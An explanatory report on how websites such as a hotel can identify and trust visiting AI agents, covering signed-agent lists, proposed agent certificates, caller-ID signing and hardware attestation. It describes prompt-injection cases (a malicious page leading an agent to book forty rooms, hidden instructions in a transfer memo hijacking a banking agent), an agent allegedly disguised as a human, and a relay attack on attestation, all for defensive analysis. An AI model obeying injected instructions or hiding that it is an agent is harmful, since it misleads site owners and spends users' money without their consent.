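| Who acts for the relying party | The browser maker, for the traveller | Cloudflare, for the website | The website's filtering company | The website or its filtering company |

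A root store lists the organisations that vouch for websites, not the websites themselves. Once browser makers had accepted Let's Encrypt, a hotel could get a certificate from it without Apple or Google hearing of the hotel. Cloudflare's list has no such intermediaries, so Cloudflare has to judge every operator, and a new AI travel agent needs approval from each company whose list matters to it. The same is largely true of Visa, although an enabler can do some of the work.

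Cloudflare is also subject to much weaker outside checks than a CA. A CA pays an independent auditor every year, and anyone can read reports of its mistakes. Cloudflare reviews applicants itself. It publishes a directory of the bots it has approved, with a page on each one's traffic, so outsiders can look for a bad agent on the list, but they would have a harder time finding a good agent that Cloudflare had turned away.

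Websites, however, have more control over these lists than travellers have over root stores. Hardly any travellers change which CAs their browser trusts, but the hotel is a paying customer of its filtering company, or at least an account holder, and can change its settings or move to another company.

### The case against Cloudflare as gatekeeper

In *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, written while signed agents were still a separate category, Agent Community accepts the protocol but objects to how Cloudflare runs the programme built on it, describing Cloudflare as "the arbiter and on-ramp". Operators must apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic, and they lose their place on the list if they become inactive. Agent Community calls this "quality control for paying customers, and gatekeeping in the broader web context".

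The post argues that Cloudflare profits from this arrangement. Careful selection makes its list "a signal you can sell", and agents get the best treatment inside Cloudflare's own network, where Cloudflare validates them, applies policy and provides the analytics. The post repeatedly calls the result a moat. It also argues that new or niche agents start at a disadvantage if websites widely treat one network's list as proof of good character. Agent Community wants a neutral directory that doesn't depend on any one verifier, and standard ways for agents to state their purpose, accept a site's terms and present receipts.

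Cloudflare also sells products to the people who build agents. Its hosted browser was on the first list of signed agents, along with those of Browserbase and Anchor Browser, which Cloudflare describes as similar products. *Cloudflare launches digital wallet, tools for agentic AI identity and governance* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company added identity, digital wallet and governance tools for agents in August 2026. Cloudflare therefore competes with some of the applicants while deciding which agents are verified and running the network that enforces its decisions.

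Cloudflare's main reply is that site owners decide. Laxman writes that it is "ultimately up to the individual site owner" which traffic to allow, and Lee and Becker say customer choice is paramount. They also promise to make verification more open and transparent, and two of the registry draft's three authors work for Cloudflare. The company doesn't seem to hide its own browser from customers either, since it says its bot-detection system always gives the browser a score of 1, which means certainly automated.

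The reply is true but incomplete. A hotel that never opens its security settings has accepted Cloudflare's defaults, which block unverified bots, and small sites are the least likely to change them. Agent Community doesn't cite a case in which Cloudflare rejected a rival unfairly, and some filtering company will always have to choose the defaults. But Cloudflare has an obvious conflict of interest, and Google's position in the web PKI shows how outsiders can limit one. Google runs both a CA and a root program, but three other root programs make their own decisions, and CAs applying for admission go through a public discussion. Cloudflare could move in that direction by publishing anonymised reasons for refusals, letting an outside panel hear appeals, and offering other organisations' registries in its standard settings.

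Lee and Becker admit that this kind of trust may not extend beyond users "who can afford to be identifiable". They suggest that small sources of traffic will need something more private, such as a way to limit requests without identifying the sender.

### Approved agents with bad instructions

Even a perfectly neutral list would not stop harmful requests from reaching the hotel through a listed agent. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, argues that the new identity layer for agents will let a site identify an agent but not determine whether to let it in. If the card thief uses agent.example, or a malicious web page tricks the agent into booking forty rooms, the request still has a valid signature from a listed agent. Cloudflare similarly warns that a site may trust the operator of an intermediary without trusting every user who directs it.

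The payment schemes try to supply some of the missing information. Visa's tag distinguishes browsing from paying, though the agent chooses the tag itself. Mastercard's framework can pass on the contents of the basket, a spending limit and how long the user's instructions are valid. If the couple approved one room for up to €200, the hotel could notice that a booking for forty rooms doesn't match, and it would have a record to use in a dispute. This helps most when an agent has misunderstood its user or followed someone else's instructions, but it does little against a thief whose instructions match the purchase.

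### Amazon v. Perplexity

All these lists assume that agents want to identify themselves. Amazon went to court over an alleged exception, the AI assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get around technical barriers, according to Mondaq. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that undermined its advertising.

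Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against accessing computers without authorisation. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken this law by continuing to access Amazon's systems after Amazon told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she followed *Power Ventures*, an earlier case in which Facebook sued a company that used Facebook members' accounts with the members' permission. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had collected. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended her order while it considered the case.

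On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction. It held that when a user sends the assistant to Amazon, the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. The opinion, as quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), describes how the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. The court found Amazon's claim under a similar California law unlikely to succeed for the same reason. It added that a ban would "impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

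Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless". On 10 September the court left the decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court because the appeal concerned only the preliminary injunction.

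The ruling depended on who accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not settle whether a shopping agent must identify itself or may pose as a person. It also doesn't require Amazon to serve Comet. But it makes the anti-hacking law much less useful against agents that run in the user's own browser. A site that wants such agents to identify themselves will have to rely more on detecting them or on treating identified agents better.

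The travel agent at agent.example may not have the same protection. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court decided a new question on the facts presented. Comet's requests to Amazon came from the user's computer, whereas a hosted agent contacts the hotel from its operator's machines, so a court could more easily find that the operator had accessed the site.

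## Certificates issued to agents, and the precedent of caller ID

Cloudflare and Visa each judge agents one at a time. If agents had certificates, the hotel could choose a few CAs to trust, and those CAs would check the agents, much as they check websites for browsers. The travel agent could then show the same certificate everywhere, instead of having to apply to each company that keeps a list.

Several engineers have proposed formats for such certificates, but they find it harder to settle what the certificates should attest to. A website's certificate attests only that the applicant controlled a domain. The proposals for agents add claims about what an agent may do and how far others should trust it.

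### What an agent's certificate might contain

*X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) builds on X.509, the format that website certificates already use. The travel agent's certificate would carry a name such as spiffe://agent.example/agent/travel. The name follows SPIFFE, a scheme from company networks, where it identifies running programs. The certificate would also have an extension with nine new fields, one of which gives the version of the format. The table shows the name and the other eight fields, and whether a CA could check each as objectively as it checks control of a domain.

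| Field | Example for the travel agent | Could a CA check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name | spiffe://agent.example/agent/travel | Yes, by the usual domain check |
| Signing key | A hash of the key that signs the agent's messages | Yes, by asking for a signature |
| Owner | The travel company's name | Mostly, from company registers, though two companies can share a name |
| Platform | The service that runs the agent | Partly, if the platform proves its own identity |
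| Delegation limit | 2 | It is a rule, which a CA can enforce when it certifies sub-agents |
| Kill switch | A web address for stopping the agent | Only that the address answers |
| Capabilities | search, read_data, pay | Only that the names are in the right format |
| Agent class | 9, for procurement | Not reliably, since 2 (financial) or 8 (search) would also fit |
| Trust level | 3 | No |

Sharif requires the CA to verify the domain and that an authorised platform made the request on the owner's behalf. The CA should also check the owner as it would for an organisation-validated or extended validation certificate. Sharif leaves it to the platform and the relying party, not the CA, to check whether the capabilities are right. If the list of capabilities is empty, only the trust level restricts the agent, so an operator gets more freedom by leaving the field blank than by filling it in.

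The trust level is the field the hotel would most like to rely on:

| Level | Name | Examples of permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Unknown | Reading and monitoring |
| L1 | Registered | Searching, summarising, sending alerts |
| L2 | Verified | Sending messages, creating and changing records |
| L3 | Trusted | Paying, transferring money, approving purchases |
| L4 | Critical | Deleting data, deploying software, making large payments, all with a person's approval |

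The travel agent could look at room prices with L0 but would need L3 to pay. Sharif's rules for CAs don't include a way to decide which level an agent deserves. L2 requires "additional verification", which may include screening for sanctions, checking the owner or applying an organisation's own policy, so two L2 agents may have passed quite different checks. Two honest CAs should agree on who controls agent.example, but they could easily disagree about whether its agent is "trusted", and operators would have a reason to buy from the more generous CA.

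Sharif also tells relying parties not to accept another organisation's trust levels or capabilities unless they have explicitly set this up. That is sensible, but the hotel has no prior arrangement with agent.example, so it can rely on little more than the domain name, which Web Bot Auth already gives it.

### Sub-agents and the kill switch

Suppose the travel agent hands the price comparison to a sub-agent. Sharif's profile requires three things of the sub-agent's certificate:

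- sub-agent's trust level ≤ parent's trust level
- sub-agent's capabilities ⊆ parent's capabilities
- sub-agent's delegation limit < parent's delegation limit

The sub-agent might get L1, the single capability "search" and a limit of 0, so it can't create agents of its own. A program can easily check these rules, and they stop a chain of agents from gaining authority as it grows. But the hotel has to find the parent's certificate before it can compare the two certificates, and none of the nine fields points to the parent's. Sharif mentions a ledger that the platform could keep and a separate extension for the chain, but doesn't define the extension's format.

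Someone uses the kill switch by sending a signed request to the address in the certificate. The platform must halt the agent at once, record who asked and why, and never restart it under the same certificate. This goes further than revocation because it stops the agent itself. The draft doesn't specify whether a hotel may use the switch. If it may, the switch would help when a malicious web page has tricked an honest company's agent into booking forty rooms. But a card thief who ran his own platform could ignore the request.

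If the platform can't reach the kill switch's address, it must treat the agent as revoked. An attacker who can take that address offline can therefore stop every agent that depends on it. Web Bot Auth instead lets sites keep using saved keys during an outage.

Sharif also wants relying parties to ask the CA about revocation at every interaction. This would bring back the privacy problem that browsers had with such queries, because the CA would learn which hotels, airlines and shops the agent dealt with.

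The IETF has not endorsed any of this. Sharif's proposal is an individual draft, which anyone can submit, and no working group has adopted it. The draft also needs more work. For example, two sections give different identifying numbers for the main extension, so programs that followed different sections wouldn't recognise each other's certificates.

### Other designs, and DigiCert's passport

In an April 2026 draft, *Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)*, Sharif replaces the five levels with a score from 0 to 100 that falls when an agent is idle:

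current score = max(0, last score − decay rate × hours since the last update)

An agent that starts with a score of 80 and loses two points an hour, a rate Sharif calls typical, falls to 60 after ten hours and 0 after forty. The guest who books once a year with her own script would always arrive with a score of 0. Relying parties would report an agent's conduct to its CA, and the agent would gain up to 2 points for a success and lose 10 to 25 for breaking a policy. Thirteen good reports could therefore cancel the worst policy violation, and a thief could try to collect them from websites he had set up himself. Sharif leaves the reporting system to a later document.

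Wei (2026), in *AI Agent Identity Certificate (AIC) Extension for X.509 v3*, asks less of the CA's judgement. The person or organisation behind the agent signs a statement of what it may do, and the certificate carries that signature. In one mode, the relying party permits an action only if it is in both sets:

permitted actions = what the user may delegate ∩ what the agent's certificate lists

The hotel could verify mathematically that the holder of the user's key had approved the delegation. But the honeymoon couple would also need a certificate, which both the hotel and the airline could use to recognise them. The scheme suits a company that already issues certificates to its staff much better than it suits tourists. Wei's proposal and Hood's *AGTP Agent Certificate Extension* (2026) are also individual drafts. Hood's draft puts an agent's owner and scope of authority into a certificate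 for use with a new agent protocol.

The Agent Name Service, which security researchers proposed in 2025, combines certificates with a directory modelled on DNS. In the original design, an agent's name includes its provider, version and capability, and a registration authority checks the applicant before the agent gets a certificate. GoDaddy, which sells domain names and certificates, has built a registry based on the idea. Such a directory mainly helps someone who is looking for an agent, whereas the hotel needs to identify an agent that is already trying to book a room.

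DigiCert sells a finished product called the AI Agent Passport. According to the company's *AI Agent Trust Overview*, the passport records an agent's identity, permitted operations, owner and a named person responsible for it. Customers can list chosen agents in DigiCert's public registry. DigiCert's software, or a gateway in front of the customer's tools, checks the passport and can end the session if conditions change. This should work well when one company controls both the agent and the systems it uses. Another company's site, such as a hotel's, would first have to install software that can read the passport and decide whether to believe what DigiCert's customers say about their own agents.

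DigiCert would profit if agents had to carry certificates, so its enthusiasm is weak evidence that they should. Companies do seem to want these certificates, though. Sharif cites a March 2026 HID Global survey in which 16% of enterprises were already issuing certificates to AI agents.

### Why website certificates will not serve

The simplest option might be for the agent to use mutual TLS to show the hotel the certificate that agent.example already has for its website. Every certificate lists the purposes it may serve, so this one would have to list client authentication, which CAs used to include in many website certificates.

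Google is ending this practice. It has required new intermediate certificates to be limited to server authentication since 15 June 2026, and will require the same of new website certificates from 15 March 2027, according to Encryption Consulting's *Understanding Chrome’s Root Program Policy v1.8*. The website certificate deadline was originally June 2026. DigiCert's *Removing the client authentication EKU from public TLS certificates* gives the company's own cut-off as 1 March 2027.

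Google wants the roots in Chrome's store to serve a single purpose, which the Chrome Root Program's *Moving Forward Together* describes as authenticating websites. Ristić explains in *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication* that a root in that store may not be used for anything else anywhere. When browsers, office networks and payment terminals all rely on the same root, a stricter rule for browsers can break the networks and terminals.

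DigiCert (2025) described this in May as a rule for Chrome alone. Mozilla had signalled that it might follow, and Microsoft had announced no plans. But few CAs can do without Chrome's users, so Google's rule in effect applies to the whole public market.

CAs can still issue client certificates from separate roots that Chrome doesn't include, and Sharif's certificates would need such a root too. Somebody would then have to decide which of these roots websites should accept, and the browser makers' lists wouldn't help. Web Bot Auth avoids this problem because agent.example uses its certificate only to identify itself as a website when the hotel's filtering company downloads agent.example's keys.

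### Whether an identity should expire

Sharif's two proposals would give agents certificates lasting from five minutes to a year. Hardman, in *Where Trust Bottoms Out*, objects to using anything that expires as proof of identity. He argues that a business licence should expire because the permission it gives depends on circumstances, whereas identity means staying the same, and a company founded in 1975 "doesn't renew its identity every ninety days". He adds that a renewal proves only that a CA was willing to repeat its statement, since the holder may have kept the same key all along.

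Hardman prefers a design called KERI, in which an agent's identifier comes from its first public key and no CA has to vouch for it. The agent keeps a signed log of its key changes. Each time it adopts a key, it publishes a hash of the next key and keeps that key offline. Someone who steals the current key can sign requests with it but can't take over the identity, because the next key has to match the published hash.

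This would fix one weakness of domain names, since a card thief who bought agent.example would not also get the old company's identity. But the hotel would not learn which company was behind the identifier, and Hardman accepts that somebody would still have to vouch for facts like that. A banned operator could also quickly create a new identifier.

His objection is weaker against certificates for names than it first appears, because the name agent.example can stay the same through a hundred renewals, and the hotel can attach its record of good bookings to that name. Only the CA's evidence expires, and that evidence does become outdated when a domain changes owners.

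### What NIST has proposed

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from the American standards agency NIST, proposes a project to test how existing login and permission standards could work for agents. The project would cover agents inside companies, such as those that manage calendars, analyse security data or deploy software. The first effort excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, though later ones might include them.

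The paper consists mostly of questions, including whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only for one task, and how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that it drew more than 600 formal responses. The planned result is a practical guide with a worked example. The project page from the NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, is titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is short for super intelligence) and lists the project as still soliciting comments. DigiCert nevertheless names the NCCoE among the standards behind its passport, which makes the project sound much further along than it is.

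NIST's *Back to the Future* argues that agents should have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to whoever operates them, instead of using a user's password. It concedes that this is harder with consumers, because a business has little control over a visiting agent's identity and may not be able to tell the agent from its user. It also warns that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy to use.

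### How phone carriers sign calls

American phone carriers have already spent years vouching for other people's conduct with certificates. Scammers often falsify the number on the recipient's screen, for example to pose as a bank. The United States and Canada responded with STIR/SHAKEN, a system in which carriers sign the calls they send. FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules from the American phone regulator, describes how it works:

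1. The caller's carrier decides how much it knows about the caller and gives the call a level of A, B or C.
2. The carrier signs the level and the caller's number, and attaches the signature to the call with the location of its public key.
3. Other carriers may pass the call along.
4. The recipient's carrier verifies the signature and can use the result to help decide whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

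A Governance Authority sets the policies and chose a company called iconectiv as Policy Administrator. The administrator approves the certificate issuers, of which there were 11 in April 2026, and gives carriers the tokens they need to obtain certificates. To get a token, an American carrier must have a revenue form on file with the FCC, an industry company number and an entry in the FCC's database of plans against robocalls, none of which tests whether the carrier is honest.

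| Level | What the carrier vouches for | Robocalls among calls at this level, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | It put the call on the network, knows the customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number | 1.6% |
| B | It put the call on the network and knows the customer | 3.8% |
| C | Neither, for example because the call came from abroad | 7.8% |

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) covers calls received by hundreds of carriers that use the company's products. In that month, 54.8% of these calls arrived with a signature, the highest share TransNexus had recorded. The share was 38.0% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025).

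### What an A is worth

The levels are informative on average, since a C-level call was about five times as likely to be a robocall as an A-level one. But far more calls carry an A, and multiplying each level's robocall rate by its share of traffic suggests that A-level calls made up nearly 40% of the signed robocalls. This estimate is rough because the shares TransNexus gives for the three levels add up to 47.5% of calls instead of 54.8%. Some robocalls are also legal, such as a school's announcement of a snow closure.

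The ten signing carriers with the highest proportion of robocalls gave the best label, an A, to 71% of the calls they signed in August 2026, down from 89.4% the previous September. The FCC quotes an industry estimate that 48% of illegal calls carry an A. In its best-known case, Lingo Telecom gave A-level signatures to 3,978 calls that played an AI imitation of President Biden's voice and showed a false number. Lingo had accepted its customer's claim to the numbers without checking it.

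Some wrong labels have innocent causes. A business may rent its numbers from one carrier and place calls through another, which can't easily verify that the business has the right to use them. Or a chain of resellers may separate the carrier from the caller. But carriers also earn money from the traffic they vouch for, so a carrier that checks callers strictly risks losing customers to less strict competitors.

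The Governance Authority has done little to counter this incentive. It told the FCC that it had permanently revoked tokens on its own initiative only from carriers that failed to pay their fees or supply revenue data. It had also revoked some tokens after FCC enforcement actions and pressed other carriers to correct their labels. As far as the FCC knows, the Authority has never suspended or removed a certificate issuer. Browser makers, by contrast, have repeatedly distrusted CAs.

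The FCC's 2026 proposal would make the Governance Authority vet carriers before giving them tokens, investigate reports of wrong labels and report on its enforcement every quarter. Removing a few carriers might reduce illegal calls substantially, since one analysis cited by the FCC found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it examined.

Level A is much better defined than Sharif's L3. It has three conditions, and a carrier can look up at least some of the facts. If carriers misuse a label like that, a CA paid to call an agent "trusted" will probably do no better, unless someone is willing to remove that CA from the list. The signature has been more useful than the label, because it shows which carrier vouched for each call and so lets TransNexus rank the worst signers. A hotel could likewise ignore an agent's trust level and keep its own record of how agent.example's customers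 behave.

### Where phone calls differ from web requests

Phone calls lose their signatures in transit more often than web requests do. STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based phone networks, so a call that crosses older equipment can arrive unsigned even if an honest carrier signed it. A web request reaches the hotel's filtering company with its headers intact, so a missing signature usually means that the agent never signed the request.

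Another difference is that the FCC can order carriers to sign calls and fine those that mislabel them, while no regulator has comparable power over every agent operator in the world. However, phone carriers have to be careful about blocking calls, because a call they wrongly block might be an emergency, whereas the hotel can turn away an agent for almost any reason and lose only a booking.

An agent's operator also has more control than a carrier does. A carrier can know who its customer is without knowing what the customer will say on the phone. Agent.example runs the software that makes the booking, so it can cap the number of rooms or ask the couple to confirm the price. The hotel can also set limits, such as taking a deposit before it holds a second room, and these work whatever the level of the agent's certificate.

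## Attesting the software and model behind an agent

A phone's attestation report covers an operating system and perhaps an app. A report on the travel agent would need to cover more, because much of the agent's behaviour depends on the text it gives to a language model. Suppose agent.example runs two copies of the same program with different system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to the model). The first copy's instructions are to book only what the customer asked for, and the second's are to hold as many rooms as possible. Both copies have the same hash, but the hotel would want to accept only the first.

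### Which parts of an agent a hash can cover

| Part | Who usually supplies it | Can the agent's server measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | An AI company | Yes, if the model runs on that server, but not if the agent calls it over the internet |
| System prompt | The operator | Yes |
| Orchestration code, which calls the model and carries out its choices | The operator | Yes |
| Tools, such as a price-search service | Often outside companies | Only tools that run on the server |
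| Live inputs, such as customers' requests and web pages | Anyone | It can hash them on arrival, but has no approved value to compare them with |

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that covers most of the table. Omega combines the hashes of an agent's code, model, fine-tuning and prompts into one attested identity, and runs the model on an Nvidia graphics processor that also supports attestation. Starting a separate protected virtual machine for each agent took about 18 seconds, so Omega puts many agents in one virtual machine and remeasures only the parts that change. Omega ran about as fast as an unprotected system.

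Omega assumes that a validated component behaves as its measurement implies. This is reasonable for orchestration code but much less so for a language model. Every new prompt also needs a new approved hash, and Mihalcea notes that an agent's settings usually change more often than the platform underneath.

Checking one agent doesn't cover the other agents it calls. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulated system that compares an agent's model, tools and prompt with approved versions just before the agent runs. If that agent passes the request to another organisation's agent, nothing checks the second one.

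### A standard format for claims about agents

The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is an IETF standard for writing down the claims in an attestation report. Messous, Morand and Liu (2026), in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose extra claims for AI agents. Hardware can observe only some of them:

| Claim | What hardware can observe |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the model's weights and structure | Both, if the model runs on the attested machine |
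| Hash of the policy on what data the model may receive | The policy file, but not whether the program obeys it |
| Training dataset, and optionally the countries the data came from | Nothing, because training happened earlier and usually elsewhere |
| Strength of the privacy protection used in training | Nothing, for the same reason |
| How long the agent keeps data, such as "24h" | Nothing about copies that leave the machine |
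| Owner | Nothing |
| Capabilities and permitted web services | The list, but not whether the agent keeps to it |

A processor can sign a token that includes a claim about training data, but the signature shows only that some software made the claim. Messous and colleagues call their claims "measurable, cryptographically verifiable", but this overstates about half of them. They leave coverage of prompts and tools to possible future versions, although the hotel would care more about these than about the training data.

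The chip maker would have to supply the expected values for the hardware, the operator those for the agent, and each model's provider those for its model. A lead verifier would split the token into parts and could send each to a specialist verifier, including one that keeps a catalogue of models. If any part failed, the whole token would fail unless the lead verifier's policy allowed an exception. When the agent calls a model over the internet, it can't hash the weights, so the provider would vouch for the model's identifier instead.

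The proposal doesn't settle who would run the catalogue, so the hotel would need another trust anchor. It is also an individual draft without IETF endorsement. The February 2026 version expired in August with its security and privacy sections still blank.

### Proving which model answered

Many agents call another company's model, so the company that runs an agent could secretly switch to a cheaper model, alter the model's answers or write the answers itself. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites developers who impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain. Its system, Verifiable Execution Traces (VET), attaches proof to an agent's outputs so that outsiders don't have to trust whoever runs the agent.

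VET starts with an Agent Identity Document, which names the agent's model and tools and specifies how to verify the output of each. The hash of this document is the agent's identity:

agent's ID = Hash(Agent Identity Document)

If the operator declares a different model, the ID changes. This makes a silent switch easy to detect, but the hotel would have to decide after every upgrade whether the agent's good record still counted.

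The document can call for three main kinds of proof:

| Proof | How it works | Estimated time, compared with a direct call |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | A TEE runs the component or relays its messages, and signs a report | 1 to 1.3 times |
| Cryptographic proof | A mathematical proof shows that a given computation produced the output | 100 to 10,000 times |
| Web Proof | An outside notary helps to run the encrypted connection to a service and signs a record of it | 2 to 5 times |

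Cryptographic proofs are still far too slow for large models. One took about 15 seconds for a network with only 61,000 parameters. Grigor and colleagues therefore concentrate on Web Proofs, which need no changes by the company that provides the model. If the travel agent used one to ask a model which room to book, it would work like this:

1. The agent's server and the notary jointly open a connection to the model's provider. Neither can complete it alone.
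2. The server sends the question and reads the answer, but the notary can't read either.
3. The notary signs a commitment, a short value that fixes the contents of the exchange without revealing them.
4. The server shows the hotel the answer and the signature, and keeps its password for the model hidden.

Grigor and colleagues tested Web Proofs with five models and report that a call typically took less than three times as long as a direct one. The ratio was 1.2 to 1.8 for the first message. It rose with each message, because each one resends the conversation so far, and by the 32nd it was between 1.9 and 7.9, with four of the five models above three. Their figures for a whole 32-message session with Claude Haiku 4.5 work out at about 2.4. The overhead is modest for a short booking, but a long conversation with a fast model would slow down noticeably unless the agent summarised its older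 messages.

They also built a trading agent, VeriTrade, which gets market data through a TEE, queries Claude Haiku 4.5 for trading decisions, and publishes a proof with each one. A decision took 5.8 seconds with a Web Proof and 4.2 seconds when a TEE relayed the query to Claude instead. Anyone can use the proof to check that a trade came from the declared model and tools, but it doesn't show whether the trade was good.

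VET assumes that the model's provider is honest about which model it runs. The host can still withhold answers it doesn't like, and because the proofs don't guarantee freshness, it can reuse an old one. A dishonest operator could therefore send the hotel a genuine decision the model made for yesterday's customer.

### Tying a report to the right connection

A thief can also misuse a genuine attestation report. Suppose that the hotel's filtering company asks every visiting agent for a report, and that the real travel agent will provide one to anyone who asks. The thief could then do the following:

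1. The thief's program connects to the hotel, and the filtering company sends it a nonce.
2. The thief passes the nonce to the real travel agent and asks for a report.
3. The agent's processor signs a report containing the nonce.
4. The thief forwards the report, and the filtering company treats the thief's connection as attested.

Including the agent's public key in the report stops this version, since the thief can't sign with the matching private key. But Sardar (2026) notes in slides for an IETF meeting that the private key may leak through a bug, or whoever supplied it to the agent may have kept a copy. The thief can then pose as the agent and show the agent's genuine report. NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* records a weakness of this kind in Cocos AI, a system for running AI inside TEEs, on both AMD and Intel hardware.

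The IETF has a working group on this problem, called SEAT. According to its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, the group will write a standard that ties attestation to one TLS connection without changing TLS itself. Either side of the connection, or both, could attest. The hotel needs the client to attest, because the client is the agent, while a traveller checking a website needs the server to attest.

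The group has argued about when to send the report. *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) Architecture* (Ritz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) allows it during the handshake (the messages that set up an encrypted connection), afterwards, or both. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) argues for dropping the first option, because every method Sardar's team tested failed against relays. One affected IETF draft was withdrawn by its authors in July 2026.

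Attesting after the handshake should help because both ends can then compute a value that depends on the secrets of that connection. The real agent's report would contain the value from its connection with the thief, which wouldn't match the value from the thief's connection with the hotel. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol of this type.

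A standard probably won't be finished soon. In a poll at a March 2026 meeting, 19 of the 26 respondents had not read the latest draft on attestation during the handshake, according to the IETF's minutes, *SEAT Working Group meeting*.

### What the hotel learns from a valid report

If agent.example runs its own copy of a model on an attested server and every check passes, the filtering company has good evidence that its connection ends at a genuine protected machine with the declared program, prompt and model. If the operator had switched to the prompt that hoards rooms, the hash would have been different.

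*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes an option for operators who won't let outsiders audit their code. A language model inside a TEE inspects the private code and produces a score tied to the code's hash. The hotel would see the score without seeing the code, but it would have to trust the inspecting model's judgement.

Even an honest and thorough audit reveals less about a language model than about ordinary software. If an auditor finds that a short program never books more than one room, the finding applies to every copy with the same hash. Nobody can establish such a rule by reading a model's billions of weights. Testers can try thousands of web pages and report what the agent did, and the hash shows that the hotel is dealing with the agent they tested. But the hash doesn't show how the agent will handle other pages, and the agent may respond differently the next time it sees a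 tested page.

Supporters of attestation sometimes overlook that it doesn't protect an agent from malicious instructions in its input. The Confidential Computing Summit's *Trust Is the Next Bottleneck* (2026), slides for an industry talk, describes an attack in which someone took over a banking agent by sending a one-cent transfer with hidden instructions in the memo. It claims on one slide that an attested system would make this attack "impossible", but acknowledges in an appendix that attestation doesn't stop someone from tricking a legitimate agent in this way. The appendix is right, because a secure channel would still deliver the malicious memo to the agent.

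*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes attesting what an agent does while it runs. Its system, AEGIS, is for agents on supercomputers. AEGIS limits the files, tools and network addresses that each task may use, watches the agent's requests to the operating system, and can suspend or stop an agent that breaks the limits. It detected all four types of attack tested, typically in under a second, and raised no false alarms on the harmless tasks tested. However, the limits alone caught only 75% of attacks in one test, and AEGIS needed a list of known attack patterns to reach 100%.

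The hotel couldn't run AEGIS itself, because its monitor has to be on the agent's machine. agent.example could run one and attest to it. But a booking for forty rooms might use the same tools and network addresses as a booking for one, so the monitor would also need a limit on the number of rooms.

### Agents on the user's own device

When agent.example attests its own server, it gives up some freedom to change the software. An agent in a traveller's browser is different because the traveller owns the computer. A report on that agent would mean little unless the computer prevented its owner from altering the agent, its prompt or the browser around it, or at least revealed any change. If hotels turned away altered versions, they would be deciding what software their guests could run, which was the main objection to Google's Web Environment Integrity proposal.

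Attesting the model as well would make this worse. The guest who writes her own booking script might run a freely available model on her laptop. If she fine-tuned it, or compressed it to fit in memory, its hash would change and probably wouldn't match any in a catalogue of approved models. Her version might behave better than the original, but the hotel's software couldn't determine that from the hash.

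SEAT's charter addresses the risk of tracking by allowing for anonymous attestation by clients and ruling out solutions that reduce the privacy of ordinary TLS connections. But even if the hotel can't tell who the guest is, it can reject her for using software that isn't on its list.

### Proving that a safeguard ran

Attestation is more useful when the claim is narrower. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use it to prove that an agent's answer passed through a particular safety check, or guardrail. The operator publishes the guardrail's code and keeps the agent private:

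1. A TEE loads and measures a public program that contains the guardrail.
2. The program loads the private agent, which the TEE doesn't measure, and controls what goes in and out.
3. After each answer, the TEE signs a report containing the program's hash and a hash of the question and answer.
4. The user checks the signature and compares the program's hash with the published code.

Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud. Checking the reports exposed all 10 altered guardrails, all 100 altered reports and all 100 altered answers. The TEE made the agent and its guardrails about a third slower on average. The server cost 19 cents an hour instead of one cent, which a travel company could easily afford.

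They stress that this is not proof of safety. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails they tested, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. A dishonest operator can also study the public code and look for ways around it.

A simple fixed rule would suit the hotel better than a guardrail that is a language model. For example, agent.example could prove that its software never submits a payment until the customer has confirmed the number of rooms and the total price. An auditor could read the rule's code in an afternoon. If a malicious page caused the model to try to book forty rooms, the honeymoon couple would see the number before paying. The hotel can limit the number of rooms on its own website, but without attestation it can't tell whether the agent asked its customer first.

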